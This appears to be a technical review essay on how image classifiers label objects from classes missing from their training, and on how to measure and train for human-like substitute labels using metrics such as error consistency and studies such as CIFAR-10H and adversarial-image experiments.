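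If 50 of 51 people chose "automobile" and one chose "truck", deleting the "automobile" answers and rescaling the rest would give 100 percent "truck" based on one answer, which might be a slip of the mouse. Even if there were more such answers, they would come from people who mistook the automobile for something else, not from people who recognized it and chose the nearest substitute. Rescaling a network's probabilities had a similar weakness, as it poorly predicted how strongly a retrained network would favor trucks.

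Another test by Peterson and colleagues comes closer to the case of a missing class. The researchers showed classifiers pictures of ibexes, which are wild goats, and gazelles, which are antelopes, and counted "deer" as correct. For zebras, they counted "horse" as correct. Classifiers trained on the human percentages matched this answer key 51.4 percent of the time on average, compared with 49.4 percent after ordinary training. But the researchers chose the key themselves, so the test measures agreement with their idea of a sensible substitute.

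Lee, Kim and colleagues (2023) included missing classes in *VisAlign*, which has ten known mammals and an eleventh answer for "none of these" or "unrecognizable". They collected 134 answers for each blurred, cropped or otherwise degraded picture, but for clear pictures of other things, such as a donkey, they assumed everyone would choose "none".

They score a classifier by the Hellinger distance between its probabilities and the human ones, which runs from 0 to 1. They prefer it partly because it takes every label into account. But if the human answer is 100 percent "none", the standard formula reduces to

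$$\sqrt{1 - \sqrt{p_{\text{none}}}}$$

On clear pictures of missing classes, VisAlign measures whether a classifier abstains, not whether its wrong labels make sense. A classifier that gives a picture of a donkey 30 percent for "none" and 70 percent for "zebra" gets 0.67, and it would get the same score if the 70 percent went to "gorilla".

### Why error consistency fails on missing classes

Geirhos and colleagues introduced a measure called error consistency, which is now widely used to compare people with machines. It asks whether two parties get the same pictures right and the same pictures wrong:

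$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{obs}} - p_{\text{exp}}}{1 - p_{\text{exp}}}$$

The observed agreement, p_obs, is the share of pictures that both get right or both get wrong. The expected agreement, p_exp, is what chance alone would produce if their errors were unrelated. If their accuracies are a and b, then

$$p_{\text{exp}} = ab + (1 - a)(1 - b)$$

Suppose a classifier is right 80 percent of the time and a person 90 percent. By chance, both would be right on 72 percent of the pictures and both wrong on 2 percent, so they would agree on 74 percent. If they agree on 84 percent, κ is (0.84 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or about 0.38. A κ of 0 means they agree no more often than chance, and 1 means they make errors on exactly the same pictures.

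If a class is missing from both lists of labels, both accuracies are zero. Observed and expected agreement are then both 1, so κ is 0/0, which is undefined. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) describes the same division by zero for two classifiers that are always right. Geirhos and colleagues restrict the measure to tasks where accuracy is neither perfect nor at chance level.

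If people may answer "automobile" but the classifier can't, the classifier is always wrong about automobiles and people are mostly right. Klein and colleagues point out that κ is always zero when one party gets everything wrong and the other doesn't. A researcher might read that zero as evidence that the classifier's errors are unlike human ones, when it only reflects their different lists of allowed answers.

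The other option is to mix in pictures of known classes. Suppose half of the pictures show known classes, which both people and the classifier label correctly, and the other half show automobiles, which both must get wrong. Observed agreement is 100 percent, expected agreement is 50 percent and κ is 1. κ would still be 1 if people called every automobile "truck" and the classifier called every one "frog".

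### Agreement on the wrong label

Xu and colleagues give a similar example in their 2024 paper. Two systems may be equally accurate, but one mistakes bears for cats and the other mistakes them for books. Error consistency ignores this difference, so they propose misclassification agreement. It applies the same formula to the labels themselves, using only the pictures that both parties get wrong. Observed agreement is now the share of those pictures to which both give the same label. Expected agreement is

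$$p_{\text{exp}} = \sum_k a_k b_k$$

where a_k and b_k are the shares of pictures to which each party gives label k.

On ordinary tests, accurate classifiers and people may share few errors, which leaves little to compare. When a class is missing, both get every picture wrong, so every picture can be compared. The table below uses the invented automobiles again, with one human answer for each picture. The classifier and the human agree on 80 percent of the pictures.

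| | Person chooses "truck" | Person chooses "ship" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier chooses "truck" | 65% | 15% | 80% |
| Classifier chooses "ship" | 5% | 15% | 20% |
| Total | 70% | 30% | 100% |

Expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 62 percent. This gives

$$\kappa = \frac{0.80 - 0.62}{1 - 0.62} \approx 0.47$$

Most of the 80 percent agreement would occur by chance, because the classifier and people both choose "truck" so often. With these totals, κ cannot exceed 0.74, because the classifier chooses "truck" more often than people do.

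Klein and colleagues interpret such numbers by supposing that the classifier copies the human answer for some pictures and answers the rest independently. If the classifier and people use each label equally often, κ is the share of answers copied. Otherwise, κ must be corrected to give that share. With the correction, the classifier here behaves as if it copied the human answer for 43 percent of the automobiles and labeled the rest independently.

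The measure has a serious weakness when one label dominates. If the classifier calls every automobile "truck" and people choose "truck" 95 percent of the time, observed and expected agreement are both 95 percent, so κ is zero. If people also choose "truck" every time, κ is undefined again, despite perfect agreement.

Testing several missing classes together helps. Suppose a classifier has trained without automobiles or cats, and both it and people call every automobile "truck" and every cat "dog". With equal numbers of each, expected agreement is 50 percent and κ is 1. The combined κ is higher when the classifier chooses the same substitute as people for each class, while κ for automobiles alone measures whether the classifier and people respond to the same differences between automobiles. Both are worth reporting, along with the plain percentage of agreement.

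### Training classifiers to make more reasonable errors

If researchers can score how reasonable an error is, they can also train a classifier to avoid unreasonable ones. Olmo, Sengupta and Kambhampati (2020), in *Not all Failure Modes are Created Equal*, tried this with three sources of human expectations:

- The answers in CIFAR-10H, averaged over all the pictures in each class.
- Ratings from 50 people, who saw 36 sample pictures of each CIFAR-10 class and judged how reasonable it would be to mistake it for each of the other nine, from 0 to 4.
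- Path similarity in WordNet, which needed no new human answers.

Each source gives a table of weights, W, in which W_ck is high if label k is a reasonable answer for class c. The training loss for a picture of class c is then

$$L = -\sum_k W_{ck} \log p_k$$

Ordinary cross-entropy gives the correct class a weight of 1 and every other class a weight of 0, so it treats all wrong labels alike. Suppose a weighted loss instead gives "truck" a weight of 0.15 and "frog" a weight of 0.01 when the image shows an automobile, and a network assigns them probabilities of 70 and 10 percent. Swapping the two probabilities would leave the ordinary loss unchanged but raise the weighted loss by (0.15 − 0.01) × log 7, or about 0.27. Training on the weighted loss therefore pushes the network toward "truck" when it gets an automobile wrong.

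On the standard CIFAR-10 test, only 298 pictures were mislabeled by every network, too few for a reliable comparison, so Olmo and colleagues also used unfamiliar pictures of the same ten classes. They counted how often each network's wrong label was the closest to the true class, using an average of the three sources. They also asked people to rate 60 errors on a five-point scale from highly unreasonable to highly reasonable.

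| Source of the weights | Accuracy | Times its error was closest | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 48.8% | 780 | 0.74 |
| CIFAR-10H answers | 43.2% | 703 | 1.80 |
| Ratings of class pairs | 47.5% | 876 | 1.73 |
| WordNet | 44.9% | 1,091 | 1.74 |

All three kinds of weighted training more than doubled the human rating but lowered accuracy. Training with the ratings of class pairs lowered it by only 1.3 points, and collecting those ratings took far fewer people than CIFAR-10H. On ImageNet, training with WordNet raised the average rating of 50 errors from 1.46 to 2.90 and lowered accuracy from 79.7 to 78.7 percent.

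The network trained on CIFAR-10H answers ranked last by the similarity count but first by human rating, although its lead over the other two weighted networks was small. A score based on average similarity between classes can therefore rank networks differently from people who look at the errors. The count also favors networks trained on the sources used to build it. The human ratings avoid this bias, but the researchers chose errors far from the true class, so the ratings don't describe typical errors.

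These results don't show that the method would help with missing classes. The unfamiliar pictures all came from familiar classes, so a correct label was always available. The participants also rated errors instead of choosing labels. Someone who accepts "truck" as a reasonable mistake for an automobile might still choose "ship" for that particular picture.

A reasonable error can still be dangerous, such as labeling a death cap "field mushroom". Some safe errors, meanwhile, look strange. Olmo and colleagues point out that a self-driving car that mistakes a kangaroo for a boy will still stop, while one that mistakes it for a bottle may not. "Boy" could seem strange to someone who didn't know what the label was for.

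### What a fair test needs

A fair test would start with a classifier trained without several classes. People and the classifier would label the same pictures of those classes at the same resolution, choosing from the same list of labels. If the classifier has more labels than people can reasonably search, researchers can group them. For example, Geirhos and colleagues combined 1,000 ImageNet classes into 16 broad categories by averaging the probabilities within each category.

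People also need to know that they must choose a label even if none fits. Lee and colleagues note that people typically abstain when they see an object from outside the list, which an ordinary classifier can't do. Researchers could first ask whether any label fits and then ask for the closest one. This would measure whether people notice that a class is missing separately from which label they substitute for it.

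Viewing time may affect which class people choose. Dodge and Karam showed each picture for a tenth of a second, while Peterson and colleagues set no time limit. People may choose by appearance after only a glance, but given more time they may reason that a beaver is a rodent and pick another rodent. Neither way of choosing is wrong, but the two could give different human baselines.

Each picture needs answers from more than one person, because any one person may be careless or unusual. If 70 percent of people would choose "truck", the margin of error is about 13 percentage points with a sample of 51 and about 8 with a sample of 134. Studies should also check for careless answers. Peterson and colleagues inserted an obvious picture every 20 trials and excluded people who got fewer than 75 percent of them right. Lee and colleagues showed some pictures twice to see whether people repeated their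 answers.

Disagreement among people limits how closely a classifier can match them. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides the agreement between a model and people by the agreement among people. If two people typically have a κ of 0.60 on the invented automobiles, the classifier's κ of 0.47 is 78 percent of the human level. For a fair comparison, researchers should also compare the classifier with individuals rather than with the majority answer, which hides some of the disagreement.

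The ratio means little if people hardly agree. Xu and colleagues (2026) exclude pictures so distorted that people do no better than guessing. Accuracy doesn't work as a test for missing classes, because it is zero even when the picture is clear. Researchers should instead check whether people agree on the wrong label more than chance would predict. Xu and colleagues use the term "false lead" for a picture's tendency to draw several people to the same wrong answer, and a clear picture of a missing class may well have one.

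The test also needs a baseline for labels that the classifier uses often regardless of the picture, like the single label that Dodge and Karam's network gave to heavily distorted pictures. If a classifier labels 80 percent of automobiles "truck" but also 75 percent of frogs, the 80 percent is weak evidence that automobiles resemble trucks. Comparing each label's share across several missing classes would reveal such labels. People can have habits too, such as choosing the first button, so the order of the labels should vary.

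Finally, the precision of κ depends on the number of pictures. Klein and colleagues recommend estimating its uncertainty by resampling the test pictures with replacement many times and recalculating κ each time. They found that even with 400 pictures, the 95 percent confidence interval for error consistency can be 0.2 wide. The invented κ of 0.47 would have a similar interval, from about 0.37 to 0.58, and with 100 pictures the interval would run from about 0.27 to 0.68. Researchers who care mainly about unknown unknowns would need enough pictures to calculate κ separately for the classifier's high-confidence errors.

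## What comparisons with people have found

The direct test of whether a classifier's confusions are human-like would be to show people objects from a class left out of its training and ask them to choose among its labels. No such experiment appears to have been published. The closest experiments use images that none of the available labels fits, and researchers disagree about how to interpret the results.

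### Guessing the machine's label

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) collected images that other researchers had designed to make networks give wrong answers. Four of their eight experiments used 48 abstract patterns that AlexNet, an early image network, had confidently labeled as familiar objects, such as a round golden blob it labeled "bagel".

In the first experiment, 200 people saw each pattern with two labels, AlexNet's and one taken at random from the other 47 patterns, and picked the one they thought was the machine's. They were right 74 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance, and 98 percent of participants did better than chance.

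A random alternative is often easy to rule out. Someone might prefer "bagel" to "pinwheel" simply because bagels are golden. The second experiment therefore used AlexNet's second choice as the alternative. For the blob, this was "pretzel". In that experiment, 91 percent of participants did better than chance. In the third experiment, people chose from all 48 labels at once, and 88 percent did better than chance.

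Another group also saw all 48 labels but was asked to say what each image was, rather than what a machine would call it. This version is the most like a missing class, because people and the network each had to pick a label for something that no label fits. Ninety percent of this group matched AlexNet more often than chance.

Zhou and Firestone's best argument is that people can see that a cloud looks like a dog without thinking it is one, while a classifier can't express this difference because it must always pick a label. When people must also pick a label, they often see what the machine's label refers to. Some wrong labels may therefore seem absurd only because people can normally reject every label. The argument applies equally to classes missing from the training data.

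### How much agreement there was

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalyzed the data and objected to the earlier paper's summary of it. With 48 images and 48 labels, someone guessing at random matches the network about once on average. A participant who matched it twice was therefore counted as doing better than chance, despite disagreeing with it on the other 46 images. The method also counted half of the people with exactly one match, so about 45 percent of participants would have been counted even if they had been blindfolded. None of the 335 people in the two 48-label experiments matched the network on half of the images.

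The table shows the average agreement that Dujmović and colleagues calculated. The last column shows what share of the gap between chance and perfect agreement each result covers. People would reach the same agreement if they knew the network's answer on that share of the images and guessed blindly on the rest.

| Task | Average agreement | Chance | Share of the way to perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
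| Patterns, network's label or a random one | 74.2% | 50% | 48% |
| Patterns, network's first or second choice | 61.6% | 50% | 23% |
| Patterns, guess the network's label from 48 | 10.1% | 2.1% | 8% |
| Patterns, say what the image is, 48 labels | 10.0% | 2.1% | 8% |
| Match a label to one of eight images of colored static | 29.0% | 12.5% | 19% |
| Altered digits, original digit not allowed | 16.0% | 11.1% | 6% |
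| Photographs with a small altered patch, two labels | 73.5% | 50% | 47% |
| Objects with an altered surface, two labels | 59.6% | 50% | 19% |

A few images account for much of the agreement. One pattern that the network labeled "chainlink fence" looks like a chainlink fence. In the 48-label experiments, people chose the network's label more often than any other for only about a quarter of the patterns, and they agreed with it no more often than chance for 21 of them.

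Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were using simple features such as color to rule out labels, so they gave people four labels for each of ten patterns. One group got the network's label and three random ones. The other group got the network's label and three labels for objects that shared visible features with the pattern. For example, a glowing orange curve that the network had labeled "volcano" came with "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". People chose the network's label 49.8 percent of the time with the random alternatives but only 28.5 percent with the similar ones, where guessing would give 25 percent. The network had been more than 99 percent confident in its labels with all 1,000 ImageNet labels available.

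How often people agreed with the network also depended on the image. The researchers asked a separate group which of five patterns that fooled the network looked most and least like the labeled object, for each of ten labels. People agreed with the network well above chance on the best patterns and below chance on the worst, although the network was equally confident about both. The researchers also generated new images of static, and people matched these to the network's labels no more often than chance.

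A final experiment used 20 images to which at least nine of ten networks gave the same label. If networks share an error because of something people can also see, people should choose the networks' label more often for these images. But when the alternatives looked similar, people chose it slightly less often than chance. People agreed more with one another than with the networks, so they weren't just guessing.

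The visible features of these images narrow people's choice to a group of labels, while a network picks one label with near certainty. This difference is the best argument against reading much into the earlier results. In reply to a related objection, Zhou and Firestone say that people may miss some patterns simply because eyes are less sensitive than software. Dujmović and colleagues answer that the same algorithm produced both images on which people and networks agreed and images on which they didn't. They add that networks also fail when an object merely changes color or pose, which people can easily see.

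The two papers are compatible on the basic facts. People match the networks more often than chance on many of these images, but only slightly more often when they have many labels or similar ones to choose from. The weaker agreement matters more for missing classes, because a classifier's list often contains several plausible substitutes, such as shrew and otter for a beaver. But the researchers picked the similar labels by eye to make the task hard, so 28.5 percent may understate the agreement on a typical list.

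The images also limit what either side can conclude. An algorithm shaped each one to produce a particular label, whereas a photograph of a beaver that a network labels a shrew was not made to get that label. Photographs of missing classes contain real fur, wheels or leaves, which people and networks may both use. The two could well agree more often on such photographs, but testing this would take new data.

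### When the right label is not allowed

One of Zhou and Firestone's experiments does remove the right answer from the choices. It used 100 handwritten digits that a network misread after some of their pixels were changed. People could usually still recognize the original digit but had to choose one of the other nine. They chose the network's answer 16 percent of the time, compared with 11.1 percent for guessing.

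This experiment resembles a test with a missing class but differs in three ways. The network had trained on all ten digits, the pixel changes were meant to cause an error, and people were guessing the machine's answer instead of giving their own. A better test would show ordinary 4s to people who are not allowed to answer "4" and to a network trained without 4s.

The instructions would need care, because some people report seeing nothing in odd images. In pilot tests for *Controversial stimuli* (2019), which had people judge synthetic images that networks disagreed about, a minority reported no hint of an object in any image that wasn't natural. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) adds a "Cannot tell" button to its ten class labels, on the grounds that a forced choice mixes real recognition with lucky guesses. A classifier has no such option, so "Cannot tell" answers can't be compared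 with its labels.

Young children are sometimes in a position more like the classifier's. Ferreira Pinto and Xu (2020), in *A computational theory of child overextension*, study how children between about one and two and a half use the words they know for things they have no word for. They collected 236 such cases from earlier research and built a model around three kinds of connection:

- The two things belong to related categories, as when a child calls a squirrel "dog".
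- They look alike, as when a child calls a balloon "ball".
- They often occur together, as when a child calls a door "key".

The model estimates how likely a child is to use word w for object c as

$$p(w \mid c) = \frac{p(c \mid w)\,p(w)}{\sum_{w'} p(c \mid w')\,p(w')}$$

Here p(c | w) is higher when the object is close to the word's usual meaning, and p(w) is higher for words that children hear often. If a balloon is equally close to "ball" and "lamp", the model predicts the more common word.

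If adults chose substitutes the way children do, a score based only on meaning or only on appearance would miss some of their choices. But children are only loosely comparable to classifiers, because they may know more than they say. One child consistently picked out strawberries on hearing the word but still called them apples. Children also choose their words in conversation rather than from a fixed list. The cases come from many children and situations rather than from one set of pictures.

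### Errors on distorted pictures

There is much more evidence on classes that both people and networks know. To get enough errors to compare, researchers usually distort the pictures.

Dodge and Karam's experiment with blurred and noisy animal pictures suggests that training data strongly affects the errors networks make. The eight participants labeled clean pictures correctly 99.3 percent of the time, and the networks did about as well. On distorted pictures, networks trained only on clean ones did much worse than people. The researchers then trained the networks further, with distortions in half of the pictures. This training made the networks' confusions more like human ones and brought their accuracy close to that of people except at the strongest distortions. Developers can't fix errors on a missing class this way, because adding examples of the class to the training data would mean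 it was no longer missing.

In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues published a larger experiment comparing 52 networks with people on 17 kinds of altered pictures, usually with four to six people for each kind. They measured error consistency, or whether two parties get the same pictures right and wrong. People were more consistent with one another than networks were with people.

Klein and colleagues resampled these data to see how certain the results were. The gap between people and networks remained clear, but most differences between networks were uncertain, and each network's confidence interval overlapped with those of its neighbors in the ranking. The network closest to people was a vision transformer trained with CLIP's method. The researchers also ranked the networks in Brain-Score, a benchmark that compares networks with brains and human behavior, using only their error consistency with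 people. A CLIP-trained vision transformer came first there too, but any of the others in the top ten could have been second.

Differences in accuracy complicate these comparisons. Suppose a person labels 60 percent of distorted pictures correctly and a network labels 90 percent. Even if the network is right whenever the person is, they are both right or both wrong on only 70 percent of the pictures, against 58 percent expected by chance, so their error consistency can't exceed 0.29. Klein and colleagues point out that two people tend to have more similar accuracies than a person and a network, so one would expect them to be more consistent anyway. CLIP's lead may have a similar explanation, since it was much more accurate than the other networks on sketches and stylized pictures.

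Newer networks are more accurate, but their errors don't seem to be any more like people's. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) tested 58 vision models on pictures with unusual distortions, such as mosaics made of other pictures. They chose unusual distortions because the web collections used to train current models already contain plenty of blur and noise. Nineteen people saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and chose one of 16 categories. The best models matched or beat the best person on most distortions, but error consistency between models and people ranged from 0 to 0.4, about the same as in the 2021 experiment.

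Li, Klein and colleagues conclude that the newer models reach their accuracy with different strategies from people's. They may be right, but low consistency is weaker evidence of this when a model is much more accurate than people. The 19 participants also averaged only 600 trials each, while Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials at around 75 percent accuracy.

Accuracy comparisons also show that people and networks do poorly on different objects. *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition* showed people objects for 50 or 200 milliseconds. At 50 milliseconds, every network scored higher than people on drills, plungers and safety pins, while people did clearly better on baskets, plates and vases. These scores don't show which wrong labels the people or networks gave.

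None of these results applies directly to missing classes. Error consistency doesn't measure which wrong label the person and the classifier each chose, and every available label is wrong for a missing class. Distortion also causes errors by hiding information, whereas a person can clearly see the beaver in an undistorted photograph. At most, the results are a reason not to assume that a more accurate classifier will choose substitute labels closer to the ones people would choose.

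### Training with human reaction times

People take longer to recognize some pictures than others, and these times could indicate which pictures are hard. In *Measuring Human Perception to Improve Open Set Recognition*, Huang, Prijatelj and colleagues (2022) used them to train a network to reject pictures from classes missing from its training data.

The researchers gave participants two rows of five pictures. The top row showed one class, and participants looked for the first picture of that class in the bottom row, where the other four pictures usually came from a single different class. Participants could also answer that there was no match. The researchers recorded 211,074 reaction times for 40 classes and, after removing unreliable data, calculated average times for 12,428 pictures.

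All 40 classes were known. The researchers used some as stand-ins for new classes, because measuring people's reactions to the real missing classes would have leaked information about those classes into training.

The network has five classifiers at different depths, so it can answer early for easy pictures and late for hard ones. The researchers divided the human times into five ranges and gave each picture a target exit. A picture that took people 5.5 seconds on average, for example, should leave at the second exit. The training loss was

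$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \left| E_{\text{target}} - E_{\text{network}} \right|$$

The first term is ordinary cross-entropy. The second is the number of exits between the target and the one the network used.

They trained the network on 293 known classes and tested it with 42 missing ones. It rejected 54.2 percent of missing-class pictures, compared with 21.1 percent after ordinary training. It also accepted and correctly labeled more pictures of known classes, 36.5 percent instead of 26.7 percent, so it wasn't simply rejecting more pictures of every kind. The gain on known classes is less certain, because the results of ordinary training varied widely between runs.

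It is less clear whether the human information caused the improvement. The added term also changes how the network uses its exits, which might help by itself. Training with the same reaction times shuffled among the pictures would separate the two effects. A long reaction time may also just mean that the matching picture was near the end of the row, although averaging over several people and random orders reduces this problem.

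The most informative result about confusions comes from Huang and colleagues, who checked whether people took longer when the two classes in a question were harder to tell apart. The times for each class hardly depended on the class it was paired with, but they varied a lot between pictures. The data therefore suggest which pictures are hard, not which classes people confuse. Every question also offered a correct answer, so the times can't show what people would choose without one.

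### Training on human judgments of similarity

A more direct approach is to teach networks which things people consider similar. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) used a task in which people see three pictures and pick the odd one out. Someone who sees a boat, a dog and a fish and picks the boat is judging the dog and the fish to be more alike. A network's answer comes from the distances between its features for the three pictures. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

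The training has three steps:

1. The researchers adjust the features of a large existing network so that its choices, and its uncertainty about them, match a collection of human answers. This network becomes the teacher.
2. They sort ImageNet pictures into groups using the teacher's features, draw sets of three pictures and record the teacher's answers. This gives them far more examples than they could collect from people.
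3. They train other networks to match those answers.

They then collected new human answers for three kinds of choice. Broad choices compare very different things, fine choices compare things within a category, and boundary choices test whether a network can identify where a category ends. The table gives the range across networks.

| Kind of choice | Before training | After training | Agreement among people |
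|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
| Fine | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
| Boundary | 70.4–93.7% | Up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

Networks can score higher than people because the researchers compared them with people's majority answer, which is easier to match than one person's. The networks improved most on the broad choices, where some had barely beaten guessing. Many were already good at telling categories apart, which ordinary classifier training rewards.

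Size and language training don't seem to be enough to produce this alignment. Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two Google models that handle both text and pictures. Both models did about as well as or slightly better than the better vision networks before the extra training, but substantially worse than the networks after it. Both Gemini models are now well behind the best available models. *Visual Similarity in Adult Word Extension and Artificial Word Learning* (2026) cites an earlier finding by Muttenthaler and others that agreement with human similarity judgments depends more on a network's training data and objective than on its size or design.

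The training also made the networks' uncertainty match people's hesitation more closely. On broad choices, the correlation between a network's uncertainty and people's response times rose from between −0.01 and 0.18 to between 0.48 and 0.51. The networks had no training on response times, so this is some evidence that they learned more than a list of preferred answers.

Before the training, for example, a standard vision transformer placed lizards near some plants and fruits because of similar textures, colors or backgrounds. Afterward, it placed them near other animals. A classifier that used the new features but had no label for lizards would probably be more likely to call a lizard a snake and less likely to call it a cucumber.

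Muttenthaler and colleagues didn't test classifiers on classes missing from their training data. They found better accuracy when the training and test pictures came from different subgroups of the same classes, which is like asking a classifier that has seen only black dogs to recognize a white one. Accuracy also rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs of known classes. In both cases, the correct label was one the classifier could choose.

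People may also judge similarity differently from the way they choose a substitute label. They might group dolphins with cows in the odd-one-out task but still choose "shark" when "dolphin" is missing. A network that learned people's similarity judgments could then become less human-like at choosing substitutes. To test this, researchers would have to leave a class out of every stage of training, including the ImageNet pictures that the teacher labels.
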